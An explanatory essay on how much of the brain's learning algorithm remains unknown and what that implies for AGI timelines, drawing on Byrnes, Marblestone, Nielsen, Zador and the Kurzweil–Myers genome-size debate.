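# How much of the brain's learning algorithm is still unknown, and what that implies for AI forecasts

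## What "the brain's learning algorithm" means

The brain's learning algorithm is the innate procedure by which a brain changes itself with experience. A newborn cannot speak Portuguese or find the way to school, and human genes contain no Portuguese vocabulary. A child can learn both skills within a few years, so the procedure for learning them must exist beforehand. Neuroscientists know many facts about this procedure, but nobody has yet written it down as a computer program that could learn what a child learns.

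How much of the brain's learning algorithm is still unknown matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence. Most of them extrapolate from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn by predicting text. A minority expects LLMs to fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly whatever a capable human can, and thinks AGI will come from something that learns more like a brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, argues this at length in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety see LLMs as lying on a continuous path to superintelligence. If he is right, LLM trends cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The date would depend instead on how complicated the brain's learning algorithm is, how much of it researchers already know, and whether they discover the rest piece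 by piece or nearly all at once.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) raises the same issue by asking how new a paradigm (a basic way of building AI) AGI would need. AGI might share neural networks and deep learning with today's chatbots and branch off only at the most recent step, or it might branch off much earlier.

### Nerve cells, regions and genes

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons (nerve cells) with some 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). A neuron collects signals on its branches, the dendrites. If the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends a sharp burst of electricity down a long fibre called the axon. The ends of the axon then release molecules called neurotransmitters, which excite or quiet the next cell. The junction between the two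 cells is called a synapse. Synapses vary in strength, so the same burst may affect the next cell strongly or hardly at all. Some molecules, the neuromodulators, spread more widely and adjust whole regions over seconds to minutes.

Plasticity is any lasting change in nerve cells or their connections that results from activity. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that pathways strengthen with use and weaken without it, and changes in synaptic strength are still the standard explanation of how brains store what they learn. But plasticity includes much more than learning in the everyday sense. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes compares it to the variables that practically every computer program has. One of his examples is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that strengthens when the mouse wins fights and makes it more aggressive afterwards.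 This is close to a counter that stores a single number. Finding plasticity in part of the brain therefore doesn't show that there is a general-purpose learner there.

Five brain regions come up often in this debate. The cortex is the folded outer sheet, and people rely on it for language, planning and detailed vision. The striatum lies beneath it and helps to select actions based on past reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but holds more than half of its neurons, and is best known for coordinating movement. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, body temperature and other basic drives. The brainstem runs breathing and many reflexes, and it has a small visual system. Byrnes groups the cortex, striatum and cerebellum as a Learning Subsystem, which starts out useless and improves with experience, and the hypothalamus and brainstem as a Steering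 Subsystem, which works from birth.

A person's genome is the whole DNA sequence they inherit, and it is nearly identical in every cell. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA and, usually, builds a protein from the copy. Neurons and liver cells differ because they express different genes.

Biologists use "epigenetic" in two senses, and arguments about the brain switch between them. The embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the word in the 1940s for the "whole complex of developmental processes" that leads from genes to a finished organism. *Scrutinizing the epigenetics revolution* (2014) traces a second, molecular sense to later work on how a cell selects which genes to express. Most researchers now use the molecular sense, which refers to chemical marks on DNA, or on the histone proteins it winds around, that affect gene activity without changing the DNA sequence.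 Huang (2022), in *Towards a unification of the 2 meanings of “epigenetics”*, observes that the two schools rarely interact. His version of the older sense is about networks of genes that switch one another on and off until the cell settles into a stable pattern. Because enzymes constantly add and erase the chemical marks, he doubts that the marks can hold a memory without a feedback loop to sustain them.

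The remark that "epigenetics makes the brain far more complicated than its genes" can mean two different things. It may mean that marks on DNA carry information the brain needs in order to learn, or only that a great deal happens as an egg develops into an adult, which nobody disputes.

### The parts of a learning algorithm

An artificial neural network shows the parts more clearly than a brain does, because somebody wrote them. Its "neurons" are small sums. Each multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. The weights play the role of synaptic strengths, and at the start they are random, so the network's output is garbage. In outline, the program that trains it looks like this:

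```
weights = random numbers
repeat for each example:
    output  = network(weights, example)
    error   = loss(output, target)
    weights = weights - rate * gradient(error, weights)
```

The last line is the learning step, written mathematically as w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w. Here L is the error, η ("eta") is the rate, and ∂L/∂w is the slope, which is how fast the error grows when a single weight w increases slightly. If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the rate is 0.01, the program lowers the weight to 0.48, and the error should shrink slightly. The program updates every weight at once and repeats this many times. Working out the slope for each weight is credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many connections to change and in which direction.

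| Part | In the program | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Learned content | the final weights | a language, the layout of a town |
| Learning rule | the last line | when one synapse strengthens or weakens, and by how much |
| Architecture | `network` | which regions connect to which |
| Hyperparameters | `rate` | how fast a region learns, and at what age |
| Training signal | `loss` | innate reward signals, such as the pleasure of sweetness |

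The same five lines will train a network with a thousand weights or with a hundred billion. That is the main reason to keep learned content apart from everything else in the table. An adult's knowledge is enormous and tangled, and so are the weights of a trained LLM, but in the LLM's case no engineer had to design the tangle. Byrnes leans on this contrast when he says that reverse-engineering a learning algorithm is a much simpler task than reverse-engineering what it has learned. (The five lines do flatter the program a little. `network` and `gradient` stand for further code, and a full specification has to include it.)

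The contrast does not show how long the other rows are for a brain. Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" to describe a system that produces nothing useful until it has learned within one lifetime. He concedes that the cortex could in principle have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts and still meet this definition, though he does not believe the cortex is like that.

Researchers who otherwise agree with Byrnes see most of the complexity in the training signal. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution built many specialized ones, which switch on in different brain areas at different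 ages. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed much the same in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). Young squirrels attend to acorns and human infants to faces, although the parts of the brain that do the learning are built in much the same way in both. If innate rewards explain differences like that, the brain could have a short learning rule and a long list of rewards.

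Marblestone and Byrnes also disagree about where the gap is. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone writes that modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules but has neglected training signals. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a very different kind of learning algorithm that is still undiscovered. When a forecaster asks how much is missing, the answer will depend on which row of the table the expert has in mind.

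### Three kinds of unknown

Neuroscientists correctly say that they do not understand the brain. That covers at least three kinds of ignorance, which have very different consequences for anyone who wants to build something.

Part of what is unknown about the brain's learning algorithm is a principle that nobody has found. The cortex has about six layers of cells, each with characteristic wiring, and Byrnes counts dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Marblestone similarly says that no one knows whether the cortex approximates the method that trains artificial networks or, if it does, what it is training itself to predict. Byrnes argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a simulation that does what the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models. This test seems a little too strict, since a simulation based on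 a correct theory of the cortex could still fail without the right reward signals. Even so, the limits of existing simulations are fair evidence that no theory has yet prevailed.

Other unknowns are details that nobody has measured, such as the exact learning rate in a given patch of cortex or the full set of connections between two regions. An engineer who understood the principle could often get by without these details, by trying several values and keeping the one that works. Where measurements exist, the engineer can copy them. Byrnes makes this point about a 2016 map of the human cortex with 180 distinguishable areas, which is complicated but doesn't have to be invented again.

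Some details of the brain may not matter for building AI at all. A machine that does science has no obvious need for a sense of smell. Byrnes goes further and calls the entire cerebellum optional, because people born without one can live independently and hold a job. He also cites infants who recover, sometimes fully, from damage to other parts of the brain. These cases are suggestive, but they show only that those brains could manage without the lost part when everything else was still in place.

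Nobody can reliably sort the facts in advance. According to Quanta Magazine, it takes an artificial network of five to eight layers to match the behaviour of one biological neuron. That complexity might be essential, or it might be an accident of building with cells. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, reported in preliminary work that networks learned better when his team let the artificial neurons fire at different rates. He also warns that biological detail uses computing power, and speaks of a "sweet spot" where the detail is still worth including. Whoever first gets a brain-like system to work will have a much clearer idea of where that spot is. Until then, the number of open questions in neuroscience is a poor measure of the distance to AGI, because it lumps all three kinds of ignorance together.

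### Short, and still hard to find

"How complicated is it?" has a precise version. The description length of something is the number of bits in its shortest full specification, a bit being one yes-or-no choice. For a string of digits x and a fixed programming language, it is the length of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : program p prints x }

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, because one line of code prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Switching programming languages changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages. No general method computes K, but every specification that works sets an upper limit on it, which is why people in the debate cite the genome as an upper limit on the information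 in a newborn's design.

A million binary digits of π, starting at the ten-millionth place, look like coin tosses, but a short program can print them. Someone given only the digits would find that program very hard to recover. Even if it were only 100 characters of 7 bits each, there would be 2⁷⁰⁰ candidates to try. That is more than 10²¹⁰, while the observable universe has perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms. Once someone proposes the right program, though, checking it takes moments.

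The brain's learning algorithm could be simple and still take a long time to find, though people often assume that a simple algorithm will be found soon. Byrnes does not make that assumption. He points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

Neuroscientists have an advantage over the person with the digits, because they can examine the brain directly and test partial ideas. A program for π with one wrong character prints nonsense, but a learning algorithm with a part missing may still learn something, though less well. Much of the disagreement between people who expect gradual progress and people who expect a jump is about how much worse it would perform. If a half-correct algorithm performs half as well, people will have warning before the complete one is found.

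### Three events behind "sudden discovery"

People who say that brain-like AI would arrive suddenly may mean any of three events, which can be years apart: somebody finds the algorithm, somebody gets it to work, or it becomes useful enough for others to notice.

Backpropagation, the method that computes the slopes in the program above, is a good example. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote the influential paper on training neural networks with it in 1986. In the 1990s computer scientists were still working with networks of three layers. They reached dozens and then hundreds of layers only in the 2010s, about 25 years after the paper, once they had learned to run many of the calculations at the same time.

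The transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs, took much less time. Alexander counts five years from its invention in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022, and he argues that the next wait would be shorter because most of those five years went into scaling up and the large computers now exist. This argument is reasonable for the step from a working method to a useful one, but weaker for the earlier step of getting the method to work at all. Having a large computer does not explain why a new learning algorithm fails to learn, and Byrnes lists the building work (fast code, training runs, "working out all the kinks") as a separate job from understanding the brain.

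The sudden change Byrnes predicts is in the last stretch of development. He expects a brain-like system to go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to being superintelligent (much better and faster than humans at working things out in nearly every field) in at most two years, and possibly in no time at all. He also says that most of the work is in getting a system to the point of being relevant. He doesn't rule out either five years or a hundred for understanding the cortex, striatum and cerebellum well enough to build their counterparts. His view is therefore compatible with the algorithm itself being worked out slowly, through findings that get little attention outside the labs that make them.

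## The argument that the core of human intelligence is simple

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes claims that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack and nobody has found yet. His evidence is that humans, who differ little from chimpanzees in evolutionary terms, invented farming, computers and rocket ships all with the same brain design. When a reader replied that the brain's algorithm was surely too complicated for anyone to find soon, Byrnes answered with an argument about rocket engineering. He considers it stronger than the argument from the small size of the genome, but weaker than the argument that the cortex looks much the same throughout.

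### The generality argument

As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. People can learn rocket engineering.
2. Our ancestors' environment contained nothing like rocket engineering, so natural selection cannot have prepared the brain for it in particular.
3. The brain's learning algorithm must therefore rely on regularities that rocketry shares with the Stone Age world. Byrnes suggests a few: patterns tend to recur, things often consist of other things, and patterns tend to stay within a small stretch of time and space.
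4. An algorithm that assumes so little about the world cannot be very intricate.

People learn rocket engineering with a lot of help. One commenter under Byrnes's post pointed out that a brain needs 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults, before it can reason well, and knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. Byrnes replied that children who grow up without any grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Another of his examples, which depends even less on schooling, is that people who try an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot get much better at controlling it within hours, without any redesign of their brains. Help from culture also does little to weaken the argument, because the more that books and teachers contribute to making a rocket engineer, the less the innate algorithm has to contribute. That algorithm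 might even be simple enough that AI researchers already know it.

Whether the ancestral environment contained anything "like" rocket engineering depends on how loosely one uses the word. A commenter objected to the farming example because hunter-gatherers already had techniques for getting more out of wild plants, and farming is not far removed from them. Even if each generation took only a small step along the way from tending plants to irrigation to hydraulics, a student today covers the whole distance in about twenty years with the same kind of brain, so one algorithm has to handle every step. Byrnes agrees that toolmaking, botany and animal tracking resemble rocket engineering in a broad sense, but he thinks the similarity is so general that it supports his case.

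The core of human intelligence may be less general than Byrnes suggests. Many kinds of knowledge fall between "patterns recur" and "rockets burn fuel", including knowledge of solid objects, three-dimensional space, quantities and causes. Innate help with any of these would have been an advantage that natural selection could favor, and rocket engineers use them all. Language is a harder case for his view, because engineers learn mostly through words and symbols. If humans have innate machinery for grammar, their general ability to learn depends partly on a specialized mechanism. When a commenter asked about such a "language instinct", Byrnes answered that, with some caveats, he thinks a general learner would come up with grammar anyway. People also handle nesting outside language, when they recognize a picture inside a picture or make a plan that contains a smaller plan, which is a good reason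 to doubt that nesting needs its own machinery. There could still be innate help with other aspects of grammar, or with space and number.

### Does generality imply few parts?

The step from few assumptions to few parts is the weakest in the argument. Generality alone is cheap, as this very short learner shows:

```
for each program, shortest first:
    run it for a limited time
    if it reproduces everything observed so far:
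        use it to predict what comes next
        stop
```

This search through programs assumes little more than that short explanations are more likely than long ones. With unlimited time, and a rising limit on how long each program can run, it could learn rocketry or anything else that follows rules a program can express. It is useless in practice because there are far too many programs to try, as in the search for the program that prints π.

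A brain has to learn from a few decades of experience using slow cells, so most of its description length might specify whatever makes a general learner fast enough to be useful. Such a learner has to decide what to attend to, which memories to keep, how to protect old skills while it learns new ones, and when to stop thinking and act. Solutions to these problems need not assume anything about savannahs or rockets, and there could be five of them or five hundred. The generality argument therefore limits the kinds of parts the core can have much more than it limits their number.

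Special-purpose parts can also form a general system if the right mechanism coordinates them. A computer processor has separate circuits for adding numbers, comparing them and moving them around. None of these is general, but together they can run any program that fits in memory, because a control circuit reads each instruction and sends it to the right place. Anyone who thinks the brain is a collection of specialized parts has to explain what coordinates them, particularly for tasks that none of them evolved to do. If the answer is "a learning algorithm", the disagreement with Byrnes is mostly about how many specialized parts the brain has in addition to that algorithm.

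One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* expected the brain's algorithm to combine many innovations that each help a little, because evolution proceeds by small changes and each usually has to be useful by itself. The commenter made up a figure of 20 innovations for illustration and noted that the genome has ample room for that many. The layers of the cortex alone could embody at least six. The commenter conceded that one innovation might account for most of the total value.

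Byrnes replied that AI researchers already know and use many of the brain's ingredients, such as feedback loops and several forms of learning from reward or prediction. He thinks the cortex holds the missing ingredient. Another commenter suggested that rats may already have every fundamental idea. In this view, much of the evolution between rats and humans went into problems such as growing blood vessels to supply a bigger brain, whereas an engineer enlarging an AI system would change one number and buy more chips. Both replies give reasons to expect fewer than 20 undiscovered ideas, but neither shows that there is only one.

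A small core can still take a lot of work to discover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, even though it took many years of research to reach. He added that the brain seems to him far more complex than an LLM.

Byrnes also considers the objection that if a simple and much more powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. People did overlook these simple ideas, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to find them. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, is closer to the situation in AI. Many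 capable people have worked on it for a long time, and its proof could still turn out to be either elegant or enormous. The comparison therefore shows only that failure to find something is weak evidence that it is complicated.

### How much of the brain anyone has to understand

Byrnes's claim of simplicity covers only the part of the brain that lets people figure out things they have never encountered. Something in the brain also specifies exactly which muscles to contract in order to vomit, but a builder of brain-like AI could leave that out. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to understand the brain's whole algorithm until after superintelligence exists.

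This makes the claim much more plausible, but also harder to test, because a defender could declare any complicated discovery to be outside the core. The vomiting circuit is easy to exclude. Curiosity is harder to exclude, since a general learner that never gets curious may not learn much, and the same goes for whatever makes infants attend to speech. Marblestone expects to find most of the complexity in innate training signals like these. Greenblatt objects that leaving out the reflexes isn't enough to support Byrnes's claim. He expects even the parts of the brain that learn from scratch to be more complex than an LLM, and he guesses that a version of them as simple as an LLM's core would perform much worse.

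The most convincing evidence for a simple core would be a description of it, and *Foom & Doom 1* does not contain one. Byrnes says that his guess about how little computing power the algorithm needs rests largely on "lots of opinions" about exactly what the brain computes, and he declines to defend it there. He also says he desperately hopes that the people trying to discover the algorithm keep failing until there is a better plan for making it safe. Several readers think he is withholding details on purpose. Greenblatt says Byrnes might be unable to argue for his views because of "infohazard" concerns, meaning the information would be dangerous to spread. For the same reason, a commenter who had worked for a long time in a lab that built detailed models of the cortex chose not to ask Byrnes for his reasoning. The commenter still expected reproducing how the cortex learns to take a good deal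 of work and experimentation.

If Byrnes is right about the danger, keeping quiet is sensible. But outsiders then have only indirect arguments, such as the one about rocket engineering, and cannot check whether he has a specific algorithm in mind that would work. They should give his confidence less weight than they would give a design they could examine.

### Intelligence as many interdependent parts

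Eliezer Yudkowsky is now known for warning that superintelligence could arrive suddenly and kill everyone. His early paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2007) took nearly the opposite view from Byrnes on simplicity. It describes intelligence as many interdependent subsystems and rejects the idea that one simple principle explains them all. The paper divides the system into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level uses the one below it, so thoughts combine concepts, and concepts draw on the senses.

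The paper compares these subsystems to organs. A heart helps a hunter catch prey, but its job is to pump blood, and without it the whole body stops working. Yudkowsky argued that many parts of the mind are likewise specialized for a function inside the system rather than for a task in the outside world. This is a good reply to the generality argument, because such parts would be as useful to a rocket engineer as to a hunter, so a mind could need dozens of them and still be completely general.

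Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already proposed something similar in his "Society of Mind" theory. He thought that intelligence comes from a large number of simple and very different processes, and wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick". Michael Nielsen discusses the theory in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Two kinds of evidence seem to favour the theory. Anatomists find hundreds of brain regions with different structures, and many human behaviours depend on particular regions that are in similar places in everyone. Anthropologists and psychologists also find that some customs and habits, from music and dance to pronouns and swear words, appear in every culture.

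Nielsen finds this interesting but not compelling. Planets, comets and stars move in very different ways, but Newton explained all their motions with one law of gravity. Different brain regions could likewise result from common principles. The cultural evidence seems an even weaker objection to Byrnes, because universal taboos and tastes might come from innate drives that he already puts outside the core.

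The success of LLMs also counts against the early Yudkowsky view, at least as a claim about what intelligence requires. Engineers trained a fairly uniform network on a great deal of text, without designing separate modules for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Whatever the models have that resembles concepts formed during training. The brain might still depend on dozens of innate parts, since evolution may not have produced the simplest solution. But LLMs make it harder to argue that a machine must have those parts too.

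### Deep learning as the core already found

Some people agree with Byrnes that the core is simple and think AI researchers already have it. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued since 2015 that the brain is a universal learning machine, a general learner whose specialized abilities mostly come from experience. He thinks no secret is left to find, because researchers worked out most of the necessary architecture decades ago and then had to wait for enough computing power. He says a mouse brain contains all the main components of a human one on a smaller scale. In his view, language and culture set humans apart by letting each person absorb what earlier generations learned, and an AI trained on human writing absorbs this knowledge too.

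A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* defended a similar position, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's judgment that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter pointed to several newer architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, that perform about as well as the transformer. If quite different designs perform about equally well, most of the gains probably come from scale, and there may not be a much better design to find. Another commenter answered that the designs might all have the same limit because they share an approach. That seems right, since all of these networks learn by gradient descent, mostly from predicting text, and comparing them cannot show what a very different learning algorithm would do.

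The same defender of deep learning suspected that it seems messy because people can see its parts, and that they think the cortex's algorithm is elegant because it hasn't been discovered yet. This useful warning applies equally to anyone who assumes that the cortex must be doing deep learning because no one has shown what else it does.

LLMs have improved a great deal since that exchange in June 2025. A participant who worked a lot with mathematics complained at the time that OpenAI's o3 model got non-trivial proofs wrong at least 95 per cent of the time. That description doesn't fit the best models in autumn 2026, which can solve research-level problems. Byrnes had written that LLMs got their power almost entirely from imitating human text, and so had a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. Another reader asked whether models would get past that ceiling by training on problems where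 a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, it now looks more likely that they will than that Byrnes's ceiling will hold.

This progress makes Byrnes's claim that the core of human intelligence is simple more believable. A fairly short training program, with enough data and computing power, has produced systems with a wide range of skills that nobody built in one by one, which is roughly what the generality argument says about the brain. But each new success also makes it harder to defend his other claim, that the core is still undiscovered.

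Byrnes expects LLMs to achieve a lot through scale and engineering labour, so their achievements don't settle the matter. He is interested in how a system becomes good at something new. If an AI company wanted a model to run a restaurant, he would expect engineers to collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or to build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human restaurant owner has to do either. Greenblatt thinks this difference will matter little if AIs can do such preparation for themselves quickly and cheaply. The strongest evidence for Cannell's side would be a model that starts an unfamiliar job and improves over several months as a person would, without anyone retraining it specially. High scores on mathematics problems are weaker evidence because they don't show whether a model can learn this way.

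Byrnes's example of something LLMs will never do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Nobody has reported a model doing this. One reader objected that hardly any humans could do it either. Byrnes replied that he meant the example to illustrate how much was missing, not to define AGI.

### Leaving the question open

Nielsen thinks no existing evidence is strong enough to show whether a simple algorithm for intelligence exists. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* he admits to a "prejudice" in favour of one, partly because science has often found simple explanations for things that looked hopelessly complicated. His examples include gravity, the periodic table and evolution by natural selection. They are a reason not to dismiss the idea, but they are famous because the simple explanations worked. Scientists have also studied the immune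 system extensively, and the explanation of how it works is still long.

His main reason for optimism is practical. Researchers who believe that a simple algorithm exists will try bold ideas, and may discover more than pessimists whose beliefs are better justified. This is a good reason to choose a research project, but forecasters can't use it as evidence that the algorithm exists.

Nielsen's actual expectations are much less optimistic. He doubts that anyone will ever write a program of a thousand lines or fewer that at least matches human thought. He wrote this before modern LLMs existed, and his doubt is now less clearly right than it probably seemed then. With existing software libraries, a programmer can now train a small language model using a few hundred lines of code. But the leading models need far more code, as well as huge collections of human writing.

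Nielsen ends with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who was asked for his opinion during a heated debate about AI in the 1980s. Schwartz said that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen agrees that simple, powerful ideas are the key, and expects that AI will need many of them. A hundred such ideas might take generations to find, even if they could all fit in a single textbook.

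## What the size of the genome says about the design

The size of the genome may limit how much information the undiscovered ideas behind the brain's learning algorithm contain, even though nobody can count those ideas. The inherited instructions for building a learning brain have to fit into a fertilized egg, and nearly all of them seem to be carried in DNA. Biologists know how much DNA the egg contains, and it isn't very much.

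### Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers quarrelled in public about what the size of the genome implies about the brain's design. Kurzweil started from the human genome's three billion base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA), which hold six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. He estimated that lossless compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes, and that roughly half of those concern the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

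Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the premise was "utterly false", because the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools, along with some conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then takes shape through interactions between cells, of which biologists understand only a tiny fraction. For Myers, the genome is the data and the development of the organism is the program. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he said Kurzweil would reduce to 12 bytes. Yet its effect depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment. (The 12 bytes are unfair to Kurzweil. Compression shrinks repeats much more than it shrinks genes, and the sequence that codes for RHEB would keep most of its 138 bytes.)

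Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He wanted to rebut people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He also said that the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

Myers quoted this answer in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) and rejected it. He argued that if later interactions add information to a process, the amount it started with puts no upper limit on its complexity. Similarly, you can't learn how much information is in Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel chip. He accepted that the cortex is repetitive, but argued that each of its pyramidal neurons is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome does not specify the differences.

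Kurzweil was right on the narrow question of description length. A process can turn a simple start into something complex, but "run this process from this start" is still a complete description of the result. A short program, for example, fully describes a million digits of π. Only information from outside the process can make the description longer. A chip's design doesn't include Microsoft Word, which programmers wrote and somebody installed. The counterpart in a brain is learned content, which a specification of the learning algorithm can leave out. Any differences between individual neurons that don't come from the genes must come from experience or chance. A builder who needs neurons to differ can use a random number generator, as programmers already do to set the starting weights of artificial networks.

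Kurzweil's argument still has a gap, which Myers came close to identifying when he complained that nobody could yet work out how a protein folds from its sequence. The length of the shortest description depends on the language used, though the difference between two languages is at most the size of a translator between them. The genome doesn't have to describe folding or diffusion because physics makes them happen in the cell, but a programmer who wanted to run the genome on a computer would have to add a simulation of that physics. The laws are short to write down, but no computer could run them for a whole embryo. The programmer wants a description in terms of circuits and learning rules, and no theorem guarantees that this is as short as the genome. It probably is shorter, since it can leave out everything a cell does to stay alive, but that is a judgement about biology and doesn't follow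 from information theory.

Myers had a stronger case about dates. Kurzweil allowed two decades, until 2030, for understanding the brain's basic principles, but did not estimate how much neuroscientists knew in 2010 or how much they still needed to know. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which took a position between the two men, added that neuroscientists keep finding further levels of complexity as they learn more about the brain. The size of the genome measures the length of the design, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of that design anyone has worked out.

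### The arithmetic

Kurzweil's sum is easy to redo with better figures, and it helps to set it beside the cost of listing every connection in the brain:

```
whole genome:   3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits  = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits   ≈ 775 MB
conserved part: 3.3 × 10⁸ base pairs × 2 bits  = 6.6 × 10⁸ bits   ≈  83 MB
synapse list:   10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits        = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits  ≈ 460 TB
```

Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to store. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives the length as 3.055 billion base pairs for one set of chromosomes without the Y. People inherit two sets, but the second is so similar to the first that it adds little information.

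Most of this DNA may have no important function. Random mutations accumulate over millions of years except where natural selection removes them, so a stretch that has stayed the same across many species probably has a function. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports a comparison of 240 mammal species that found selection acting on at least 11.6 per cent of the human genome. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier, lower estimate, which would bring the 83 megabytes down to about 63. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because DNA that became useful only recently in one line of descent is easy to miss. But much of the conserved DNA must serve the liver, the blood and the rest of the body.

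Kurzweil's estimate of 50 million bytes therefore looks about right, though not for the reason he gave. Lossless compression is unlikely to shrink the genome that far. According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, 53.9 per cent of the complete sequence is repetitive. Even if the repeats took up no space, the rest would come to about 350 megabytes. Getting near 50 requires discarding the DNA that is not under selection. Assigning half of what remains to the brain is a guess.

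The estimate for the synapses comes from *A critique of pure learning* (2019) by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. He reasoned that naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 10¹¹. A list of all the connections needs one such name for every synapse. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the brain could have anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons, but either extreme still gives 36 or 37 bits. The list leaves out the strength of each synapse, so it is, if anything, too short.

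A list of the human brain's connections would be about 600,000 times as long as the whole genome. (Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than his own numbers give.) The genome therefore cannot specify each connection individually, and no plausible correction to the figures would change that. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, however, has room for such a list. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds some 200 million.

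In a human brain, rules, chance and experience have to make up the difference. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Rules can be short compared with the wiring without being simple, but people easily confuse the two. *A critique of pure learning* says that even a short set of rules can wire up a very large number of neurons. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* describes Zador as arguing that the rules "must be simple", which is a much stronger claim. Printed at 2,000 characters to a page, 83 megabytes of rules would fill about 40,000 pages, which nobody would call simple or expect to guess.

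Genome size also doesn't show how close the design comes to the limit. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than the human one, but no one thinks its brain takes 40 times as much information to specify.

### How much of an animal's ability is innate

Zador drew a very different conclusion about AI from the bottleneck than Byrnes did. Engineers at the time trained image classifiers on about ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question nearly every second for months to collect that many. Many researchers concluded that children must have a much better learning algorithm that needs no labels, and that progress in AI depended on discovering it.

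Zador doubts that this can be the main explanation, because many animals have even less time to learn than children do. A colt walks within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt at birth. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection favours such head starts. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while a competitor begins at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, the first will win, other things being equal. Zador therefore thinks that the main explanation is innate wiring, and that evolution built in much of what engineers now use training data to teach.

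This is a convincing account of spiders and burrows, but it bears less on Byrnes's question of how people get good at things that no ancestor ever did. Zador himself calls humans an outlier for the time they spend learning. Many of his examples could also belong to what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. For example, monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, and Zador takes this as evidence of innate machinery for faces. The brainstem's small visual system could produce that preference without any face-specific design in the cortex.

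Zador and Byrnes agree more than their slogans suggest. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, and he sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. He expects the step from mouse-level to human-level AI to be small. His argument may even support Byrnes's arithmetic, because the more of the 83 megabytes encodes instincts such as burrowing, courtship and the fear of snakes, the less remains for a general learner.

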